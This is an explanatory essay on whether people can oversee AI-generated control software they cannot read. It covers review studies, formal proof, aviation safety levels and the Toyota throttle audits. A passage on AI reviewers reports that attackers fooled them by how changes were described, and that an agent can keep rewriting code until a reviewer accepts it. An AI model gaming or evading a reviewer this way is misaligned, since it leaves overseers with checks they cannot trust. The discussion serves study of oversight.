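# Human oversight of machine-written control software that people cannot read

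## What control software is and what people read it for

Control software reads sensors and commands a physical device in a repeating cycle. It keeps an airliner level, meters fuel into an engine and stops a factory tank from overflowing. Engineers have traditionally read such software before letting it run a machine. AI agents, which use a language model to plan, write and test code with little help, now produce it faster than people can read it. Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on writing programs that other people can follow. On 23 July 2026 he announced that he no longer reads any of the code his agents write.

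*Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reprints the statement. Martin would lose the agents' productivity if he read their code, so he surrounds them with "extreme constraints" instead: several kinds of test, quality metrics, and measures of how thorough the tests are. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) reports that in August he still barely looked at the code, but told other developers to read an agent's audit of its own work very carefully, especially the part about what the agent had not done. By mid-September he had moved towards less checking rather than back to reading the code. He thought the agents had improved so much that he no longer needed his constraints, and that perhaps nobody needed more than very loose ones, according to a post quoted in *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026).

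Other programmers disagree with him. Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, had posted "I read the code" three weeks before Martin's announcement. Huxiu's *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, presents both posts, along with engineer Cindy Sridharan's view that people who cannot debug a program cannot claim to own it. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, accepts only three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: a proof of concept, software for one's own use, and a cyber attack, where somebody else bears the risk. Osmani (2026), who discloses that he helps build a tool that writes code, expects in *The Code Nobody Reads* that every industry will stop reading most of its code once it has some other good reason to trust it. He says the pace depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks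 miss, which for control software can mean the loss of an aircraft.

### From requirement to plant

A control program runs in a repeating cycle. In each cycle it reads its sensors, computes a response from the readings and any data stored in earlier cycles, and sends commands to actuators, the motors and valves that move things. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives 10 to 100 cycles a second as ordinary rates. The physical system under control, which engineers call the plant, responds to the commands, and its response affects the next readings. A small error in one cycle can therefore grow over the following ones.

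Source code is one link in a chain that starts with a requirement, for instance that the throttle must close when the driver releases the pedal. Engineers often turn the requirement into a model, a diagram or set of equations that describes the behaviour they want. Programmers or tools turn the model into source code, the text that people can read. A compiler translates the source code into machine code, which the processor runs to control the plant.

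Each step can go wrong separately, and engineers divide the checking into verification and validation. Verification shows that the software meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Validation shows that the specification is what people want and fits the physical world. A person reading source code can compare it with the requirement it is meant to meet, but she cannot see faults in later steps, such as a mistake by the compiler or a sticking valve.

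### What reading is for

The obvious reason to read code is to find faults, but reading finds fewer of them than people suppose. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, according to the figure Osmani cites, and those were mostly about small logic errors. Much of the benefit came from shared knowledge of the code and better solutions to the problem at hand. The study covered ordinary Microsoft products, so the 14% may not apply to flight computers, where reviewers work under stricter rules.

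People who oversee control software read it for several reasons besides catching coding errors. They can check that it does what was intended, since a function can run exactly as written and still do the wrong thing. After an accident, investigators read the code to work out how it produced a fatal command. Engineers who want to change one part read the code first to learn what else depends on it. Reading a program also gives someone grounds for approving it. Seemann imagines a judge telling a developer that the court cannot send a language model to prison but can sentence the person who signed off on the release.

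He also concedes that reading was never foolproof, and there is some evidence of how much it misses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a retrospective test of an automated reviewer on bugs that the company's engineers had missed and that had caused incidents on its chat service. The reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

People may be unable to read code because there is too much of it, because it is obscure, or because no source text exists. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but the number of lines is what matters to the person reviewing them. Fowler's *Fragments* of July 2026 reports that software developers at a retreat that month came to a similar view, that checking code rather than writing it now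 holds projects up.

Obscurity is a separate problem. Even a short program can be impossible to understand if every part of it alters the same data. People write such programs too, and researchers have begun to measure how well people understand code that AI wrote. In the remaining case there is nothing to read, because the controller may be a table of numbers that an optimiser computed or a neural network's weights, or its buyer may receive only machine code. Hiring more reviewers helps when there is too much code to read, but it does little when the code is obscure and nothing when the controller is a table of numbers.

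If reading is a means, then oversight needs a definition that does not depend on it. People oversee a piece of control software in a meaningful sense when they can

- say what the system must do, in terms they understand and can dispute;
- refuse to release it, on evidence that reaches them in time;
- notice when it breaks a requirement in operation;
- explain a failure afterwards, well enough to say which link in the chain gave way;
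- change the system and know what else the change affects.

An outsider can check each of these abilities, for instance by asking to see the requirements or an example of a release that somebody stopped. A signature adds responsibility but does not replace the abilities, and a person who signs without them is there to take the blame.

*I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (Bouchery, 2026) shows how the list applies. Bouchery too has stopped reading the code, and he relies instead on a written specification and on tests that his agent derives from it before writing any code. He can say what his application must do, and the specification guides later changes. It is less clear whether he could explain a failure in code he has never looked at. He seems to share this doubt, since he still makes the agent keep its code readable for when someone needs to read it.

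### One function, read, tested and proved

Take a function that limits a throttle command to the range 0 to 100, where 0 means closed and 100 means fully open:

```
limit(command):
    if command < 0:    return 0
    if command > 100:  return 100
    return command
```

The function takes a few seconds to read, and a reader can check that each of its three cases is right. If she knows the car, she may also ask what happens when the command is 4,000. No driver can produce that command, but a broken sensor can, and the function turns it into 100, which is full throttle. The code does what its author intended, but the author forgot about broken sensors.

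Testing means running the function on chosen inputs. The inputs −20, 50 and 150 should give 0, 50 and 100, and together they run every line. If the second line mistakenly compared the command with 149 instead of 100, all three tests would still pass, but a command of 120 would be returned unchanged. Tests at 100 and 101, which an experienced tester would add, expose the fault. Mutation testing, one of Martin's constraints, is a way to find such gaps. A program alters the code, say from 100 to 149, and reports whether any test fails.

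A fast computer can test this function on every possible input. If the command is a 32-bit whole number, it has about 4.3 billion possible values. Testing everything becomes impractical once the software has a memory. For example, it might store the current throttle position and move it by at most 5 points per cycle towards the limited command. Its behaviour then depends on the sequence of commands, and two commands in a row already allow about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

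A proof covers all inputs without running the program, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. "The result lies between 0 and 100" is a poor specification, because a function that always returns 0 meets it and the car never moves. A full specification adds that a command already in range must come back unchanged, anything lower must become 0 and anything higher must become 100. A tool derives proof obligations from the code and the specification. These are logical statements that a person or a program must prove before the code counts as meeting its specification. For example, one obligation for the last line of the function is that a number neither below 0 nor above 100 lies between 0 and 100.

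A solver is a program that tries to prove or refute such statements automatically. Here it searches for an exception and proves that none exists. Given the faulty version with 149, it would find an exception, such as 120.

The version with a memory needs an invariant, a condition that holds at every step of the run. Here, the invariant is that the stored position lies between 0 and 100. The position starts at 0, which is in range. If it is in range before a cycle, it is also in range afterwards, because the program moves it towards another number in the range without overshooting. The position therefore stays in range for any number of cycles.

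Solvers are large programs and can contain faults. Some therefore output their reasoning as a proof, which a much smaller program, the proof checker, accepts only if every step is valid. The guarantee still depends on other things being right that it does not itself establish, and these are called the trusted base. For the throttle, the trusted base includes the proof checker, the compiler, the processor and the wiring that makes 100 mean fully open. It also includes the specification, which says that anything above 100 must become 100. When the broken sensor leads to a value of 4,000, software proved to meet that specification will therefore open the throttle fully. A test with the sensor unplugged would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to run it.

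### Safety levels, and why testing runs out

How much checking a program needs depends on what happens if it fails. In civil aviation, the guidance document DO-178C sorts software into five levels on this basis and assigns a number of objectives to each (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*). DO-178C also requires traceability, so that a reviewer can follow each requirement to the code and tests and back.

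| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: crew under strain, passengers in distress | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No coverage requirement |
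| E | No effect on safety | None for verification | No coverage requirement |

The three throttle tests above would meet the coverage requirement even at level A, but they miss the fault with 149. Coverage measures which parts of the code the tests have run, and a line can contain a wrong number even if every test runs it. This is one reason DO-178C also calls for tests based on the software's requirements.

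Safety standards for cars and factories use comparable scales. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, runs from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Engineers often match aviation's level A with SIL 4 and put ASIL D nearer to SIL 3, but the match is rough. ASIL ratings depend partly on whether a driver could still control the situation, while SIL ratings are tied to target failure rates.

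The strictest targets on these scales are about one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli asked whether testing could ever establish such a figure. If a program fails at random at a constant rate, the expected time to observe *r* failures is the mean time between failures, multiplied by *r* and divided by the number of copies on test. At one failure in a billion hours, the expected time to see one failure with one copy running is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Their worked example uses a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, for which the expected time is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with ten thousand. A single failure is also very little evidence for estimating a failure rate, so a serious test would need to run even longer.

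They considered ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another is to have separate teams write three versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version errs once in a million inputs, independently of the others, the vote fails about three times in a million million. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. AI has made extra versions easy to produce, but versions from one model may well share its mistakes, and measuring how often they fail together at such low failure rates takes as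 much testing as the original problem.

Cheap computing is a stronger objection now than it was in 1993. A million simulated copies, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete ten billion hours of operation in ten hours. But the result would hold for the real machine only if the simulated plant behaved like the real one and rare inputs, including the failing sensor, occurred as often as they do in service. Something would also have to judge whether each answer was correct, which Butler and Finelli already counted among the difficulties.

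Later writing has not overturned the argument. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, by Littlewood, finds that people can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 even though it recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. DO-178C instead sets objectives for how people build and check the software. A developer who drops human reading from level A software therefore cannot make up for it by running more tests. The missing confidence has to come from proof, from a tool that authorities have separately approved, or from something outside the software that limits the damage.

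## Experiments on how well people understand code that AI wrote

People learn a program partly by writing it, so a developer who leaves the writing to an AI may understand it less well, even if she reads every line. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure this loss. The participants were mostly students and developers working on small, ordinary programs, none of which controlled a machine.

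### Planted faults

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, ran the experiment that comes closest to a reviewer's job. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each received three small Java programming tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one task by themselves, solved another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the remaining one.

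Once the solutions passed a set of tests, the experimenters planted faults in them, such as a plus changed to a minus or a limit that was off by one. The participants then had to find the faults in code they had written themselves, code they had produced with the AI, and a solution they had never seen to the remaining task. Nobody had told them about this part beforehand, so they had no reason to study the code harder than usual. Everyone worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), so each person's results could be compared across conditions. The experimenters also varied the order of the tasks and which task went with which condition.

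| | Own code | Code from the AI chat | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| False alarms among the places marked | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People found 11% more faults in their own code than in the AI's code and finished 20% sooner. The main measure was the time per fault found. After adjusting for the task, its order and the participants' skills, it was 32.5 seconds for people's own code, 41.6 for AI code and 87.2 for unseen code. The difference between own code and AI code is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be tiny. The difference between AI code and unseen code is much clearer, so prompting an AI and fitting its answer into a program evidently teaches people something about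 the code.

The AI chat also cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15. Saving ten minutes seems worth thirty seconds of extra searching, unless the extra missed faults have serious consequences. The participants did not spend the saved time on checking. Screen recordings show that they tested about as much with the AI as without it, and ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially.

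The participants who relied most on the AI had the worst results. They kept most of the lines it produced and pasted the task description into the chat instead of rewording it. Participants who rated themselves as more proficient with AI tools also took longer to find faults in the code they had generated. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who rely heavily on an AI may differ from the others in unmeasured ways.

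The experiment's design probably overstates how well people find faults in code they wrote themselves. The planted faults were changes to working code, so an author could spot them by remembering what was there before. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code this way, compared with 34% in the AI's code. But a real fault often comes from the author's own misunderstanding, like that of the programmer who forgot about broken throttle sensors, and is hard for the author to find by rereading the code. This is a good reason to have somebody else review it. However, that person sees the code for the first time, and participants missed a third of the planted faults in unseen code, even though each solution was a single short method.

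### More finished work, less understanding

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several activities at once, which none of the developers knew. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The effect size was 0.74, so the gap was about three quarters of the typical spread of scores within a group. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill that people need most when AI code goes wrong. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to debug. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to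 11 minutes composing questions.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) used a larger program, a sports website of 3,818 lines. Fifteen graduate students each added one feature without AI and then a similar one with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. Their scores on questions about the program barely changed, from 52% without Copilot to 48% with it (p = 0.59). Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the website better, which should have raised their scores. The study shows that people can get much more done without understanding more, but fifteen people are too few to tell whether they understood less.

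Two bigger experiments asked people about code they had just produced. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 participants, including 14 professional developers, do one task with AI and one without. With AI they completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median share of questions they answered correctly fell from 100% to 87.5%. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students who used the agent built better games but understood them much less well, with an effect size above 0.8, conventionally considered large. All the students then had to extend their games without the agent, and those who had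 used it did little better than the others, although they started from better code.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report the main contrary result in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*. They gave 21 students a realistic change to make in a web shop of nearly 250 files, with or without ChatGPT. On a scale from 0 to 1, average comprehension was almost the same, at 0.62 without AI and 0.59 with it. But each group had only ten or eleven people and scores varied widely, so the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.2 in either direction. That is wide enough to include a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found.

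Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the average obscures differences between types of developer. Eight participants whom they call "AI-steered" scored only 0.36, and none of them could finish a task without AI. This is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because the researchers used the comprehension results when they sorted people into types, which makes a low score for one type unsurprising. Three of the eight had also worked without AI throughout the experiment, so ChatGPT cannot have caused their poor scores.

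The experiments make a moderate loss of understanding likely, at least when people let the AI do most of the writing. The size of the loss depends on the test. Balepur and colleagues tested what people remembered of their code in half of the questions, and showed them only short snippets of it in the other half. A reviewer can see all the code, as the participants in the planted-fault experiment could. Several of the studies used chat assistants built on models that are now old. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it gives people fewer reasons to look at the code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss than chat assistants, because people using agents do not even have to compose questions.

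### Naur's argument

In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur explained why this might happen. He argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of their program, meaning an understanding that lets them explain how the program relates to the world it deals with, say why each part is the way it is, and judge how best to change it. The code and its documentation record only part of that understanding.

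In one of Naur's examples, a group of programmers set out to extend a compiler that another group had built. They had the full documentation and the original group's advice, but they still proposed changes that would have wrecked the compiler's design. The original group saw the problem at once. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that newcomers cannot revive it from documents alone. If he was right, a program that an agent wrote and nobody studied is dead in this sense from the start.

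Developers now describe a milder form of the problem as cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 articles and posts by practitioners, defines it as a growing gap between what software does and what its developers understand. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, studied such a gap using 621 diary entries by 207 Swedish students. Some pasted in code that worked, but weeks later could not change it because they did not understand even its syntax. Others had turned to the AI because they did not know the subject, so they could not tell when it was wrong. The debt is hard to notice because the tests can keep passing.

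One reply to this is Seemann's concession that reading code was never foolproof. The experiments support him, since people missed more than a tenth of the planted faults in short methods they had written themselves the same day. Naur's own argument also weakens the case for reading, because if documents and code cannot convey the whole theory, a reviewer who only reads the code never had all of it either.

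The reply is more convincing as an argument against relying on reading to catch faults than as an argument against the need for understanding. Reading catches faults imperfectly, and a better check, such as a proof, can replace it. It is less clear what could replace an engineer who knows why a limit is 100 and what else depends on it. When people wrote the code, a reviewer who did not understand something could ask the author. If an AI wrote it, she can ask the AI or the developer who prompted it, but the developer may not know.

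### A checking tool at a car supplier

AUMOVIO, which supplies parts and software to carmakers, has tried out AI with engineers who write safety-critical code. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with separate functions for generating code, editing it, and checking it against rules modelled on the car industry's coding standards. Developers can run the check themselves on any code, because a model is poorly suited to deciding whether code it has just written needs checking.

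Nine developers used the assistant for two weeks in their normal work and then filled in a survey. When they recalled which function they had used most, the checking function received four of the ten votes and the other two received three each. The developers also ran the check on code that people had written. Only one of the nine said that the generated code always followed the rules.

The developers were cautious even though the AI's code had scored better than their own in C, a language common in control software. The company's existing C functions broke an average of 2.45 coding rules each, compared with 1.22 for those from the best AI configuration. But the checker only detects patterns in the text of a single function. One common rule requires a function to check that data exists before using it. AUMOVIO's engineers often leave this check out because they know that another part of the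 program has already done it, and the checker counts the omission as a fault. The AI adds the check everywhere and scores well. In a car's control unit, the extra checks take up memory and make it harder to work out whether each cycle will finish on time.

The reason for leaving out the check is part of what Naur called the programmers' theory of the program, and it appears in neither the function nor the checker's rules. An auditor who relied on the scores would prefer the AI's code for the wrong reason. She also could not tell a deliberate omission from a mistake without asking someone or tracing every call to the function.

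### Can AI explain the code, or review it?

Even if AI causes the gap in understanding, a few results suggest it might also help close it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, two participants who let the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86% on the quiz, while the four who simply delegated the work averaged 39%. Some of Ahmad's students rewrote the AI's code and made sure they understood it before using it. There is also evidence from outside programming. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI did better on a test taken without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares several trials, reports gains mainly among people who asked for explanations. In a group of trials with 1,222 participants, people who had used AI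 did worse on later work without it, mainly those who had asked it for solutions.

Other results are less encouraging. Balepur and colleagues found that the six students who asked the agent to explain the code understood it no better than those who pasted in the task description. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file did better than those who accepted everything automatically, but they already knew more about web programming. They still fell short of the average for students who had written their own code. In the Copilot experiment, the participants who understood least spent 24% of their time looking at the assistant's responses, compared with 8% for those who understood most. After writing some of the code, those who understood most went back to it almost five times as often as those who understood least.

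These comparisons are all between people who chose how to use the AI, and some of the groups are tiny. The results fit the idea that an explanation helps people who are trying to understand the code and who check the explanation against it. Most people with a deadline are trying to finish the task rather than understand the code. Ten of the fifteen Copilot users said it had not helped them understand the program, and several had never asked it for that kind of help.

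Even a correct explanation can fail to reveal a fault. An AI could truthfully say that the throttle function turns every command above 100 into 100. A reader who was satisfied with that explanation would overlook the broken sensor, as the author did.

When AI reviews code that AI wrote, the reviewer may be the same model as the author or a closely related one. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that two such models could miss the same defect, but they did not measure how often this happens. The worry is reasonable, because even programs written by separate human teams fail together more often than chance would predict. Zinovyeva and colleagues also cite work by Mitropoulos and colleagues, who found that the way a change is described sways AI reviewers. In that work, an attacker who could practise on a copy of the reviewing system got past it in every case tested. An agent that keeps rewriting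 its code until an AI reviewer accepts it is running a similar search, though not as a deliberate attack.

AI reviewers can still catch bugs that people miss, as Anthropic's retrospective test showed. But most of the evidence on AI reviewers is about bugs, and catching a bug doesn't necessarily make a person better able to explain or change the program.

### Reading 100,000 lines

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the AI agents' changes that developers accepted into public software projects had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for accepted changes written by people. However, for 40% of the agents' changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human changes. AI code receives more independent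 review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author.

The experiments don't give a speed for carefully checking a large control program. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, reading all of a 100,000-line program would take 500 hours. One person doing four hours of concentrated reading a day would need 125 working days, or about six months. At 100 lines an hour it would take a year, and at 400 lines three months. An agent could rewrite the whole program many times in the meantime, and each change would make some of the reading out of date.

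At the rate that Oertel and colleagues measured for unseen code, a reader would miss 33 of 100 faults in the program. A second reader would miss 11 of those 33 if her chance of finding a fault did not depend on whether the first reader had missed it. More than 11 would probably remain, because faults that are hard for one reader to find tend to be hard for the next. The measured rate may also be too high, because the participants were searching a single method and knew that it contained faults.

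It is unclear how far these results apply to control software. Reviewers of flight software are specialists who work from written requirements, with checklists and analysis tools, and they may well find more than two thirds of the faults in a short piece of code. But the programs they review are far larger, and a fault may lie in the interaction between two parts that are each correct when read alone. An outside reviewer is also new to the code whether a person or an AI wrote it. For her, AI mainly changes how much code arrives and whether anyone can answer her questions about it. Experts who audit a program after an accident are in the same position, and this is one reason some developers would rather have people review the specification than the code.

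The experiments also left out the plant, the physical system that the software controls. A careful reader can find a plus sign changed to a minus from the code alone. But to see that a command of 4,000 should close the throttle instead of opening it, she has to know how the sensor fails and what the car will do next.

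## The Toyota throttle software: expert audits of code that was hard to read

Between 2010 and 2013, two teams of experts examined the throttle software of the 2005 Toyota Camry. People had written the code, and both teams had months to read it, but the teams still disagreed about whether the software could make the car speed up by itself.

### The throttle and the complaints

The throttle is a valve that controls how much air enters the engine, and therefore how much power the engine produces. In older Camrys, a mechanical linkage connected it to the accelerator pedal. Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the linkage with sensors on the pedal and the valve, a motor that moves the valve, and software in the engine's control unit. One processor in the unit runs the engine and a second monitors it. The software also has fail-safes. For example, if one of the two pedal sensors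 fails, the software limits the throttle opening to about 18 degrees.

From 2000 to 2010, the US road safety agency NHTSA received 9,698 complaints of cars accelerating against the driver's wishes, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. These figures come from NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), the report of a study NHTSA had requested. The complaints were not clear evidence of a fault in the electronics, because they rose after publicity but did not consistently rise when a model switched to the electronic throttle.

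### NASA's four months

NASA's software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010. Its appendix, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, describes unusually good access to Toyota's engineers. The team met them four times a day and sent them more than 100 requests, which colleagues in Japan worked on overnight. But the code could not leave the offices of Toyota and its lawyers, and it ran to more than 280,000 lines, with comments in Japanese.

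The team relied heavily on tools. Three static analysers, Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno, searched the code for suspicious patterns without running it. A model checker called Spin explored every possible run of simplified models of a few critical parts. The engineers also built working models of the throttle functions, compared them with real cars, and used a timing tool to estimate the longest time a task could take.

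Coverity issued 418 warnings, or 0.74 per thousand lines, counting comments. NASA considers a figure near or below one a sign of well-managed development, and none of the warnings led to a cause of unintended acceleration. The program's 9,273 global variables, which any part of it could read or change, were harder to check. The team estimated that checking them all by hand would take 17 to 34 weeks, at least as long as the entire software study. Toyota said it had done such a check, and NASA found no discrepancies in a small random sample.

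Other checks remained incomplete. The timing tool could not analyse any of the chosen functions without manual help, and Toyota treated the processor's details as a trade secret. Toyota had no test set-up for the whole program, and NASA began building one in July, too late to produce more than preliminary results.

The team found the most concrete fault by dissecting a pedal from a car whose owner had complained. A tin whisker, a hair-thin metal growth, had connected the pedal's two sensors. When the team reproduced the fault, the software sometimes accepted the false signals, and the throttle responded jerkily and could open fully, but releasing the pedal always closed it.

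NASA found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself. It could not exclude two possibilities: a precise pair of pedal faults that looked like a real command, and a malfunction in the main processor that the monitor failed to detect. NASA wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less careful when he announced the result, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period" (*Embedded Expert*, 2013).

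### Barr's eighteen months

Lawyers for people suing Toyota then hired Michael Barr, a specialist in software built into devices. He and three colleagues had access to the code for about 18 months, in a secure room in Maryland. In October 2013 he testified in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout, aged 76, had been leaving an Oklahoma highway in 2007 when her 2005 Camry sped out of control, according to her lawyer. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz (Claims Journal, 2013).

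*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for Barr's testimony, describes a specific way the software could fail. The program consists of 24 tasks that take turns on the main processor. One of them, which the public documents call Task X, calculates how far the throttle should open. The operating system keeps a record of which tasks are active, and a single wrong bit in that record can stop a task. If Task X stops, a separate task holds the throttle motor at the last command, and pressing or releasing the accelerator has no effect. Task X also contains all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described, so they would stop with it.

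A watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the processor unless the software checks in regularly, should catch this. In the Camry, a timer routine did the checking in, and it kept running when most other tasks had stopped. In Barr's table of single-task failures, only one of the 24 made the watchdog restart the processor, and 15 went undetected in at least one vehicle test. In a test that stopped Task X, a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour went past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. Any combination of the 24 tasks could stop, which gives about 16.8 million (2²⁴) cases before considering what the car was doing at the time.

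### Complexity measures

Barr also used numerical measures to argue that the code was too tangled to trust, including cyclomatic complexity, which for a simple function is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The throttle function that limits a command to the range 0 to 100 makes two decisions, so it scores 3, and three tests can cover its independent paths. In the Camry, 67 functions scored above 50, which Barr called untestable, and the function that computed the throttle angle scored above 100, which he called unmaintainable.

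The score is only a rough guide to how hard code is to read. A function that looks up one of 60 error messages can score 60 and still be clear, while a function with no decisions scores 1 even if it changes data that ten other tasks use. Counting global variables captures some of the difficulty caused by shared data, but people disagree about how many are acceptable. Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, told the jury that the academic standard was zero and that 10,000 was unsafe, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013).

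Cummings (2017), a software engineer whose company has since worked for several carmakers, points out in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* that Koopman had never seen Toyota's code. Cummings counted at least 68 global variables in 8,552 lines of a program from Koopman's own research group, or about 8 per thousand lines. He considers this close to Toyota's 10 per thousand, but the Toyota figure assumes a million lines of code. NASA counted about 564,000 lines in the Camry program, including comments, which puts Toyota at 16 or more per thousand, at least twice the density of the research group's program. Cummings is still right that the number of global variables does not show that anything went wrong.

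Barr told the jury that NASA had found more than 7,000 violations of MISRA C, a set of coding guidelines for car software. The counts in NASA's table add up to 7,134, but 7,037 of those violations concern three rules about macros, which are shorthand that the compiler expands into code. Macros can make a program harder to follow, but most uses of them are not faults.

So NASA could see signs of good management in the same program that Barr called unreasonably bad. Auditors can use such measures to decide where to look and to estimate how long the reading will take. The measures are less useful as a target for AI agents, because an agent can split one function with a score of 100 into 30 functions with low scores and leave the program no easier to understand. Martin still included quality metrics among the constraints he placed on his agents.

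### Why the audits disagreed

NASA had already considered the kind of failure that Barr described. One of its tables lists a single memory corruption that opens the throttle, along with the other conditions needed for the fault to escape detection. The two teams disagreed mainly about whether those conditions held.

NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, and that the software kept duplicate copies of critical throttle data. Barr says the memory had no such protection and the software kept no second copy of the target throttle angle. Toyota had told NASA that the stack, the memory for temporary data, needed at most 1,688 of its 4,096 bytes, or 41%. Barr put the maximum at 94%, not counting recursion (functions that end up calling themselves). He said Toyota had left out about 350 functions and the operating system's own use of the stack. A stack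 that overflows can overwrite other data, including the record of live tasks. NASA also never received the monitor chip's source code, and a Toyota witness testified that Toyota did not have it either. Barr's team obtained it from the supplier, Denso.

The teams also had different tasks. NASA was looking for a demonstrable fault that matched the complaints, and it could not demonstrate corruption of the software's internal data. Barr assumed that such corruption would happen occasionally in a large fleet and asked what the car would do next. Designers of safety-critical systems usually take this approach, because such a system should survive any single fault, but it provides little evidence of how often the fault occurs.

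Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they cannot repeat either audit. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult to find out how the government's study reached its conclusions. Anderson, in *Redaction in the 2011 NASA Report 'NHTSA Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation'*, found extensive redactions in three of the four appendices, including the one on software. Barr worked under confidentiality agreements, and the slides he made public are redacted.

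### Did the fault cause the crash?

Nobody has shown that the software caused a real crash. Barr deliberately stopped Task X to demonstrate what happens when it fails, but NASA found no Toyota that produced a large unintended throttle opening by itself. For the Bookout crash, Barr argued by elimination. There was no sign of a trapped pedal or a mechanical fault, a witness reported that the driver was braking, and the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. He concluded that a failure of Task X was more likely than not, but conceded in his slides that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty.

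This theory's weak point is how it accounts for braking. If Task X stops and the driver then presses or releases the brake, the monitor chip detects the mismatch, cuts the throttle and stalls the engine. For the theory to hold, Bookout must already have been pressing the brake when the task stopped, and must never have fully released it afterwards. But drivers usually take their foot off the accelerator to brake, so the last throttle command should have been small. Barr answered that one corruption could both stop the task and change the throttle command, and that people who pump the brakes often keep some pressure on the pedal. That is possible, but it requires several things to happen together. Cummings considers the theory not credible and the verdict wrong.

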